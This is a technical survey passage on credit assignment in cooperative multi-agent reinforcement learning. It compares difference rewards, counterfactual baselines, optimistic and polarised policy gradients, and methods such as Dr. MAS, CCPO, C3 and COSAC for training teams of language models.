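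D++ also changes the agents' objective, which a baseline cannot do. Suppose a second table is worth 8, needs three lifters and already has two. An agent that joins them gets a difference reward of 8, and the team earns 8. If the agent instead joins a single lifter at the first table, it gets a D++ reward of 12 because the calculation adds an imaginary third lifter, but the team earns nothing.

Zerbel and Tumer address a related problem by having a supervisor suggest the imagined partners. In their example, watching a hexagonal building takes six agents and watching a triangular one takes three. A lone agent at the hexagon gets imagined partners that do nothing, so its reward is zero, while one at the triangle gets useful partners. Teams settled on the intended behaviour more reliably with these suggestions. But the supervisor has to know which joint actions are realistic.

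A curriculum avoids imaginary partners. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer gradually raised the number of agents that a subtask required. Adding difference rewards then improved performance by up to 56%, so agent-specific credit can still be useful in tightly coupled tasks once the team earns some reward.

### Differing roles

Copies of an agent are poor stand-ins for partners with other abilities. If a point needs one robot of each of three types, copies of one type achieve nothing, however many there are. Dixit and colleagues therefore let each agent learn which types of partner to imagine, based on which ones had produced a reward before. This did over 40% better than picking the types at random, and it kept working with up to 15 types. Random picking gets worse quickly as types are added, because the chance that two random picks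 supply the two missing types falls from 22% with three types to 0.9% with fifteen.

Dixit and colleagues found that D++ with plain copies failed to coordinate mixed teams, whereas Rahmattalabi and colleagues had reported good policies for teams of three types. The studies used different tasks and training methods, and either difference could explain the conflict.

The case for agent-specific credit in general is also stronger when agents have different roles. In the sum-of-choices game, the relative noise of the shared advantage stayed low because the agents shared one policy weight. Agents that must learn different behaviour lose that benefit. This is a calculation for one simple game, and nobody has yet varied only the number of roles in a larger task.

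### Delayed effects

According to *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), working out when the useful actions happened and working out which agents took them are coupled problems, and both become harder when the only reward comes at the end of an episode.

A difference reward computed one step at a time doesn't help in a battle where the only reward is for winning. It is zero at every step except the last, where it measures only whether the final action affected the result. It worked well in the wildfire simulator because saving a cell changes the reward immediately.

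A counterfactual baseline also helps less when rewards are delayed, because it doesn't remove the noise from later actions. In such tasks, how an estimator handles time may matter more than whether its baseline is agent-specific, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of GPAE with COMA suggested.

### The climbing game

In the tasks above, the expected gradient points in the right direction, and the difficulty is noise or a missing reward. In the climbing game, the expected gradient itself points away from the best action. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the team receives:

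| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents choose A. But if agent 2 is still choosing at random, A is worth $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$ to agent 1, B about −7.7 and C about +3.7. Agent 1 therefore learns to choose C, and agent 2 does the same for similar reasons. This is relative overgeneralisation, in which averaging over an exploring teammate's actions favours the safe action, as in Hu and colleagues' three-action game. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C, A becomes better than C for agent 1 only once agent 2 chooses A more than 65% of the time.

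When both agents play C, agent 2 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this climb from C to B. The climb ends there because the team's reward falls by 37 points if one agent tries A while the other plays B.

Does a counterfactual baseline change any of this? With both agents choosing at random, agent 1's advantages are:

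| Agent 1's action and signal | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shared | +14.4 | −26.6 | +3.4 | −2.9 |
| A, counterfactual | +17.3 | −24.3 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| C, shared | +3.4 | +9.4 | +8.4 | +7.1 |
| C, counterfactual | +6.3 | +11.7 | +3.3 | +7.1 |

The averages are identical, so both signals train agent 1 to avoid A. The counterfactual advantage removes only 7% of the variance that the partner causes, because almost all of the partner's influence is in the combined term $g$.

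Experimental results are consistent with this. Papoudakis and colleagues repeated the game 25 times per episode, so the best possible return is 275. IPPO got 175, and COMA got 185 with a standard deviation of 49. COMA's figures are exactly what would result if one of five runs found the best pair, three ended at 175 and one at 125. Independent Q-learning, which has no credit assignment between agents, averaged 195, so COMA's slightly higher score than IPPO is no evidence that COMA's baseline helps.

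In the related penalty game, the best pairs of actions earn 10, a safe pair earns 2, and a mismatch between the two good actions earns a penalty $k$. If the partner acts at random, a good action earns $(10 + k)/3$ on average and the safe one earns 2/3, so learning should fail when $k$ is below −8. As expected, both COMA and IPPO reached the maximum return of 250 at $k = 0$ but only about 50 at every penalty of −25 or worse.

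The trap also occurs in longer tasks. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested two agents that must push a heavy box together to earn a reward of 10 at a nearby goal or 100 at a distant one. The agents settled for the nearby goal with both centralized and decentralized critics.

### Ignoring the bad outcomes

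Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, escaped the trap without agent-specific credit. They kept MAPPO's advantage but set all negative values to zero, so an agent never learns to avoid an action because of a bad outcome. At the start of the climbing game, agent 1's actions A, B and C have average weights of 6.0, 4.6 and 7.1. A is slightly above the overall average of 5.9, so its probability no longer falls. Once the team averages more than 7 per round, A with A is the only pair that still has a positive advantage.

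This optimistic version reached 275, while MAPPO and HAPPO both scored 175. It also got the full 250 in the penalty game at every penalty tested. Adding random noise to the advantages, which had helped MAPPO greatly on SMAC, left the climbing score at 175. Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots and a cooking game, the optimistic method beat strong baselines on 13 and matched them on the other six. It learned more slowly at first on the robots because it discards the information in bad outcomes.

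An optimistic learner can't distinguish a low reward caused by a partner's action from one caused by chance. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 20 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. An optimistic learner would end up choosing the second action about 56% of the time and average 3.3 instead of 5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards are a weakness, and suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them.

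Changing the task is another option. In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) first trained agents on versions of the task with an altered reward, which helped QMIX, HAPPO and HATRPO overcome severe relative overgeneralisation.

### A critic that knows more than the policies

A centralised critic can learn that A with A is worth 11, but the agents still don't learn to play it. Each agent chooses its action alone, so its gradient averages the critic's values over the actions its teammates currently take. Chen, Li and colleagues call this the centralised-decentralised mismatch in *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their test game, both agents choosing A earns 15, only one choosing A earns −12, and any other combination earns 10. COMA's critic valued the best pair at 14.9, but both policies gave A a probability of zero.

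Their remedy, the polarisation policy gradient, stretches the critic's values before the averaging takes place. It replaces $Q$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q(s,\mathbf{a}_{\text{curr}})\,]\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\text{curr}}$ combines the agents' currently most probable actions, $\alpha$ sets how strongly to stretch and $\beta$ keeps the numbers manageable. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the current pair earns 10. The best pair then has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$, pairs worth 10 have a weight of 1, and pairs worth −12 have almost none. With a random partner, A averages 49 and the other actions 0.67, so the gradient favours A.

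Chen and colleagues prove that this works for a large enough $\alpha$, if every agent observes the state and the joint values are exact and stay fixed. The required $\alpha$ is $\log(1/p)/\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability that the teammates play their part of the best joint action and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best values. In the test game it is 0.22. With ten agents, three actions each and the same gap, it is about 2. The best joint action would then have a weight of about 22,000 but occur only once in 59,000 random samples, so the gradient would be very noisy. The weights also magnify the critic's errors exponentially. The practical version therefore uses the lower of two critics' estimates and caps the weights.

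Of the five methods compared, this was the only one whose most probable actions were the best pair. But each agent chose A with a probability of only 0.4. If the agents sampled from those policies, they would average about 0.2 per round, while COMA's agents would get 10. The method succeeds only if the agents always play their most probable action after training.

On eight SMAC maps, polarisation outperformed COMA and four other actor-critic methods. The comparison did not include MAPPO, so it is unclear whether polarisation beats a good shared advantage. The full-observation assumption may also matter in practice. In Lyu and colleagues' guessing game, the highest-value joint action is for both agents to guess correctly, but neither has the information to do so on purpose.

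### Individual rewards and team spirit

All these methods start from a common reward. A designer can instead reward each agent for its own achievements, which reduces noise but also changes the agent's goal. An agent rewarded for its own kills may take a kill from a teammate that needed it more.

OpenAI Five, the team of five agents in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used a mixture. If $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ the team average, it learned from

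$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

The weight $\tau$, called "team spirit", rose during training, so the agents began with mostly individual rewards and ended with mostly shared ones.

If the five agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the noise from teammates, relative to the weight on an agent's own reward, is zero at $\tau = 0$, 0.33 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 2 at $\tau = 1$. If an action raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers a teammate's by 3, the agent still gains from it until $\tau$ exceeds 0.71. Raising $\tau$ during training therefore gives agents a clear signal while they learn basic skills and removes the selfish incentives later. This is a reason to use the schedule, but it doesn't show that the schedule caused the team's success, which the paper attributes mainly to larger batches and longer training.

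An experiment by Urgun and Gungor (2026) shows how much harm individual rewards can do. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, they used a language model to write reward programs for MAPPO, with a separate reward and GAE estimate for each agent. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. The chefs earned nothing when they were rewarded only for finished dishes, with the reward split equally, so they needed extra rewards for intermediate steps.

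A hand-written design reached a return of 65.6 when both chefs shared these extra rewards, but only 0.4 when the rewards went only to the chef who performed the step. The return of the best program written by the language model also collapsed when Urgun and Gungor gave the cook all the credit for placing an ingredient in the pot. The team's total reward for each placement was unchanged, but useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier stopped supplying ingredients. The supplier would still have received half the reward for every finished dish, but with about one delivery in 50 episodes, it had almost no chance to learn this.

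Chefs also learned to exploit individual rewards. The standard design gives a chef a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not anyone ordered it. Chefs trained with this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all invalid, and 386 of them contained one onion instead of the three in the recipe.

The language model did best in this kitchen when it received measurements of which actions its rewards favoured, with a return of 87.2 compared with 37.3 without them, though results varied widely over the five seeds. The best program mixed individual and shared credit, rewarding the cook with 4.5 and the supplier with 1.5 for each placement. In a foraging task where two agents must load food together, agents trained on the task reward alone scored 0.70 out of 1, so the task reward can still give agents a useful signal when they need a partner.

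### Features to look for

A designer can check most of the relevant features before training. Random play shows how often the team earns any reward. Replaying a few moments with one agent's action changed shows how quickly and strongly that agent affects the reward.

| What the designer observes | Signal it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is mostly a sum of parts that few agents affect | Agent-specific | Experiments on matrix games and navigation |
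| Agents often duplicate or crowd out each other's work | Agent-specific | Experiments on one-step problems such as bin packing |
| All agents should learn the same behaviour and share a policy | Shared is often enough | Argument from a simple game |
| Actions affect the reward at once, and the simulator can replay them | Exact difference reward | Experiments in one wildfire simulator |
| Rewards arrive many steps later | Either, with sampled rewards over many steps | Experiments that also changed the networks |
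| Random play almost never earns a reward | Neither alone; add intermediate rewards, imagined partners or a curriculum | Experiments with simulated robots and Overcooked |
| The best action is costly unless a partner matches it | Neither alone; use optimism or polarisation | Experiments, clearest in two-agent games |
| One agent prepares what another finishes | Shared or mixed rewards instead of purely individual ones | Experiments in one Overcooked kitchen |

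## Shared and agent-specific signals in teams of language models

Several language models can also work as a team. In a common arrangement, a "thinker" writes a plan, and a "solver" reads it and writes the answer. Larger teams add agents that search the web, check the result or decide who acts next. Reinforcement learning can train all the agents on one final score, such as whether the answer is correct. If a solver ignores a bad plan and still gets the answer right, a shared signal rewards the plan too.

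An action here is usually a whole message, so an episode has only a few steps. But an agent could write practically any text, so a critic can't evaluate every alternative the way COMA's critic does.

### GRPO and the shared score

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average score of a group of attempts. The team answers the same question $N$ times. If attempt $j$ gets the score $R_j$, its advantage is

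$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ scores. If two of eight attempts are correct, for example, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from that question. The rest works like PPO, with importance ratios and clipping.

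*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic multi-agent version, in which every message in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whichever agent wrote it. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a planner and its workers this way. Even with a single agent, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, which *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) links to unstable training on long tasks.

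The group mean plays the part of $V(s)$ in MAPPO, so it leaves the noise from teammates in each agent's signal.

### Agents with different score distributions

Agents in a team don't always write equally often, which causes a problem of scale separate from credit assignment. Suppose a team answers a question correctly in four of five attempts. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.5, and the wrong one gets −2. If the team called its search agent only in the wrong attempt, that agent's only signal is −2, twice the typical size for the group.

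Dr. MAS normalises each agent's advantages with the mean and standard deviation of the scores that go with that agent's own messages. In the example, the search agent has only one score, so its advantage becomes zero. If every agent writes exactly one message per attempt, all agents have the same mean and standard deviation, so Dr. MAS is identical to GRPO. Dr. MAS corrects for how often and when an agent acts, but it does not distinguish a helpful message from a useless one in the same attempt.

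Feng and colleagues show that under GRPO the expected squared gradient of agent $k$ grows with

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that agent's own statistics. They blame this factor for sudden spikes in the gradient. With pass-or-fail scores, however, it can't exceed $N-1$. Their search task used five attempts per question, so the factor could at most double the typical size of an agent's gradient, and the spikes may have other causes too.

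Feng and colleagues tested Dr. MAS on teams of Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, with shared and with separate weights. Compared with GRPO, it raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 60.8% across four mathematics set-ups and from 34.7% to 40.0% across four search set-ups. Most of the search gain came from one team of three 7B models with separate weights. Under GRPO this team stopped calling its search agent and scored 28.0%, while under Dr. MAS it scored 43.8%. The other three search set-ups gained between 1 and 2.4 points. A single 7B agent trained with GRPO scored 42.1%, so the main benefit of Dr. MAS was to prevent the team's collapse. Giving each agent only its own mean raised the team's score from 28.0% to 39.1%, and giving each only its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment between agents as a problem that Dr. MAS doesn't solve.

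M-GRPO, introduced in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), also normalises separately for a main agent and for the sub-agents it calls. It gives the sub-agents a different reward from the main agent's. Half of the sub-agents' reward is another language model's rating of how well the sub-agent did its subtask, 40% is whether the team's final answer was correct, and 10% is for valid formatting. Hong and colleagues argue that weighting the final answer more would add noise, and that weighting the rating more would let sub-agents pursue good ratings that don't help the team. Training both kinds of agent beat training only the main one on three benchmarks. Hong and colleagues did not compare M-GRPO with a shared advantage, so the result doesn't show whether the ratings helped.

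### Why teammates' messages can't stay fixed

COMA's counterfactual advantage can hold the teammates' actions fixed when decentralised agents act simultaneously. But here the solver reads the thinker's plan before it answers. The score depends only on the answer, so changing the plan while keeping the answer fixed can't change the score. COMA's formula would therefore give the thinker zero credit for every plan.

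The baseline for an agent can still use everything written before its turn. If $m_k$ is agent $k$'s message, its counterfactual advantage becomes

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid m_1,\dots,m_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid m_1,\dots,m_{k-1}],$$

where the later agents respond to whatever they read. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, derive this as a sequential version of Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility.

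Suppose the team solves a question half the time, but 80% of the time after a particular plan from the thinker. If the solver then succeeds, the thinker's credit is 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5) and the solver's is 0.2 (1 − 0.8). These add up to 0.5, the joint advantage. Kuba and colleagues' advantage decomposition lemma splits the joint advantage in the same way, except that here the task fixes the order of the agents. A perfect value network that read the conversation so far could supply both terms. Three methods from 2026 try to get agent-specific credit without one.

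### CCPO: removing an agent

Counterfactual credit policy optimisation (CCPO), from Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, compares the team's result with the result when one agent is missing. For a thinker and a solver, it works as follows:

1. The team answers each question four times.
2. The solver also answers the question four times without a plan.
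3. Each team attempt is paired with a solo attempt. The thinker's raw credit is the team's score minus the solo score, so it is +1 if only the team was right, −1 if only the solo answer was right, and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm rescales these credits with running averages, limits extreme values, and normalises them within the question.

The solver has no such counterfactual, because removing it would leave no answer. Its signal is a weighted mix of the team's score and the solo score, with more weight on the team's score if the thinker has helped in the past.

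The solo score doesn't depend on the thinker's message, so it is a valid baseline. But it is hard to see how it helps the thinker once step 4 has normalised the credits within the question. If the solver alone is always right or always wrong, the solo scores are all equal, the normalisation removes them, and the thinker gets exactly the shared GRPO advantage. If the solo scores vary, they add noise. Suppose all four team attempts are correct, but only three of the four solo attempts are. The shared advantage is zero for every plan, but CCPO gives +1.73 to the plan arbitrarily paired with the wrong solo answer and −0.58 to each of the other three.

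Li and colleagues prove that the solo score can reduce variance compared with using the raw team score. GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so this proof doesn't show an advantage over GRPO.

The results are mixed. To isolate the credit signal, Li and colleagues trained with the same optimiser, a GRPO variant called GSPO, and changed only the rewards. They also tested SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other and the ratings slightly adjust the reward. These are accuracies in per cent:

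| Team and benchmark | Untrained | Shared | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1.5B models, MATH500 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Two 7B models, MATH500 | 82.6 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| 7B with 1.5B, MATH500 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Two 7B models, MinervaMath | 27.6 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, so CCPO's lead with the smaller models amounts to 7 problems and its deficit with the larger ones to 13. Each figure comes from a single training run, and chance could explain both differences. With GRPO as the optimiser, CCPO led on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested, but scored lower on some other benchmarks. CCPO also generates and scores extra answers, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared reward equal computation.

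The thinker may also have contributed little, leaving little credit to assign. When Li and colleagues removed it from three trained teams, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

### C3: continuing from the recorded text

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, which replaces one message at a time instead of removing an agent. At an agent's turn, C3 samples several alternative messages from that agent's policy. The later agents then continue from each alternative one or more times, each time reaching a final score. An alternative's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

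In the main experiment, a "reasoner" writes two plans for each question and an "actor" writes four answers to each plan. Suppose three answers to plan A and one answer to plan B are right. The last row shows the GRPO advantage that every message in an attempt would get if all eight attempts formed one group.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the plan | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Credit for a right answer | +0.33 | +1 |
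| Credit for a wrong answer | −1 | −0.33 |
| Shared advantage, right or wrong | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

The actor gets more credit for succeeding with the poor plan, because C3 compares its answers only with other answers to the same plan. The shared advantage penalizes plan A in the one attempt where the actor answered incorrectly.

This kind of replay is easy with text because the written record can contain everything the next agent reads, so restarting from any point only requires giving the agents the same text again. A physical simulator has to restore its whole internal state, as in the wildfire experiments. Chen and colleagues' guarantee of unbiased credit requires the record to include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. If part of the system is random, the algorithm can resample that part, which adds noise. The guarantee fails if something unrecorded affects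 what follows, for example if an agent has changed a database or website in a way that replaying the text can't restore.

Replay makes the credit unbiased, but noise remains because every continuation samples new text. If $n$ alternatives share $B$ continuations equally, the variance of an alternative's credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the score after a given message. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, four alternatives and sixteen continuations, the standard deviation is 0.29. Measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance in teams with two to ten turns.

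Chen and colleagues also checked how well C3 ranks alternative plans, using 16 new continuations per plan as a reference. With four continuations, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, almost as high as the 0.73 for a second set of 16. A learned critic trained on the same kind of data reached only 0.29, and four times as much data didn't close the gap. The critic was a small text encoder, and a larger one might do better. Still, the result agrees with the finding in the wildfire simulator that learned credit can be poor where replay works.

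### What replay gained and what it cost

Chen and colleagues used C3, MAPPO and MAGRPO to train teams of two agents built on a 4B model. MAGRPO gives both agents a shared group-relative advantage. With answers limited to 512 tokens, C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five seeds, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. C3 and MAGRPO scored almost the same on two easier benchmarks.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3's large lead disappeared. The untrained team scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this to 89.5%. MAPPO reached 88.9%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. Much of C3's lead at the short limit may therefore reflect how well the agents learned to finish within it. The test at this longer limit used only one trained team per method. C3 also changes which messages the team learns from, so computing a shared advantage on C3's own two plans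 and eight answers would better isolate the effect of credit assignment.

C3 used fewer training tokens than the other methods in these experiments, despite its replays. Two plans with four answers each make 10 messages per question, while eight separate attempts make 16. In the longer test, C3 used 120 million training tokens, MAPPO 192 million and MAGRPO 214 million.

The saving depends on sharing continuations between agents and may not hold in long chains. In a ten-agent chain, sampling four alternatives for each agent and four continuations of each alternative takes 760 messages per question if no continuations are shared, compared with 160 for sixteen ordinary attempts.

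Longer chains also leave less credit to measure. Chen and colleagues tested the first agent in several teams with four alternatives and four continuations each. They measured reliability as the rank correlation between the credits from two halves of the continuations.

| Team | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
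| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise only doubles from the shortest chain to the longest, but the differences between alternatives almost vanish. The first agent in the ten-agent chain would need roughly 200 continuations per alternative, instead of four, to match the signal-to-noise ratio in the two-agent chain. That agent only restates the problem, so agents later in the chain may have more influence.

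### COSAC: fitting a sum

COSAC avoids the extra score evaluations. It models the team's score as a sum of one term per agent,

$$\hat{R} = \sum_k \hat\varphi_k(m_k),$$

and fits all the terms at once by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. The later agents then write continuations from the recorded text, but the fitted model scores them instead of the real evaluator. Each agent's credit has two parts. The direct effect is its own term minus that term's average over its possible messages. The indirect effect is how much its message changes the terms of the agents after it.

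Suppose a planner's own term is zero for both of its plans, and the model assigns a value of 0.6 to careful code and 0.2 to hasty code. The coder writes careful code 80% of the time after plan A and 30% of the time after plan B, so the expected values are 0.52 and 0.32. If both plans are equally likely, plan A gets an indirect credit of +0.1 and plan B gets −0.1. Methods built for simultaneous action have no indirect term, because their agents can't react to each other within a step.

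Regression needs messages sorted into a limited number of categories. For multiple-choice questions, COSAC uses the answer each agent selects as the category. For code, it groups messages with similar numerical representations, so two messages in the same group get the same value even if one contains a fatal bug.

The method avoids score evaluations by having the agents write more messages. With the settings of the coding test, which had four agents, 12 attempts and four continuations per agent, the agents write about 288 messages on top of the 48 in the attempts. This is worthwhile if scoring takes a lot of work, for example if a robot has to carry out the plan. The method saves little on mathematics problems, where checking an answer takes far less work than writing it.

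Deshmukh and colleagues first compared the methods in a simple game where agents act in turn and each picks one of four actions. Each method was allowed the same number of score evaluations. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible reward during training, on a normalised scale, so lower is better.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage (MAGRPO) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
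| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |

The shared advantage was best with two agents, and COSAC's lead grew with team size, as the theory of noise from teammates would predict. C3 did badly because it used most of its evaluations for replays, which left fewer for updates.

COSAC can do worse than a shared advantage when a sum of separate terms for each agent doesn't fit the reward. In a two-agent game that rewards only certain combinations of actions, COSAC's shortfall was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for MAGRPO, which uses a shared advantage. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly with the number of agents and categories.

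In small tests with language models, Deshmukh and colleagues had four 0.6B models answer ten science questions in turn, and measured the reward on those same questions during training. COSAC learned faster than MAGRPO, most clearly when the reward required all the agents to agree on the correct answer. When the reward was for individual correctness, MAGRPO finished with a slightly higher reward, 0.922 compared with 0.903.

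In the coding test, four 1.7B models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised a program. COSAC's reward averaged 0.948 over training, compared with 0.867 for MAGRPO, which was just short of a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.051$). One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC used four times its default learning rate to make up for its smaller advantages. Since the test mainly measured how fast the teams learned, part of the difference could come from the size of the updates.
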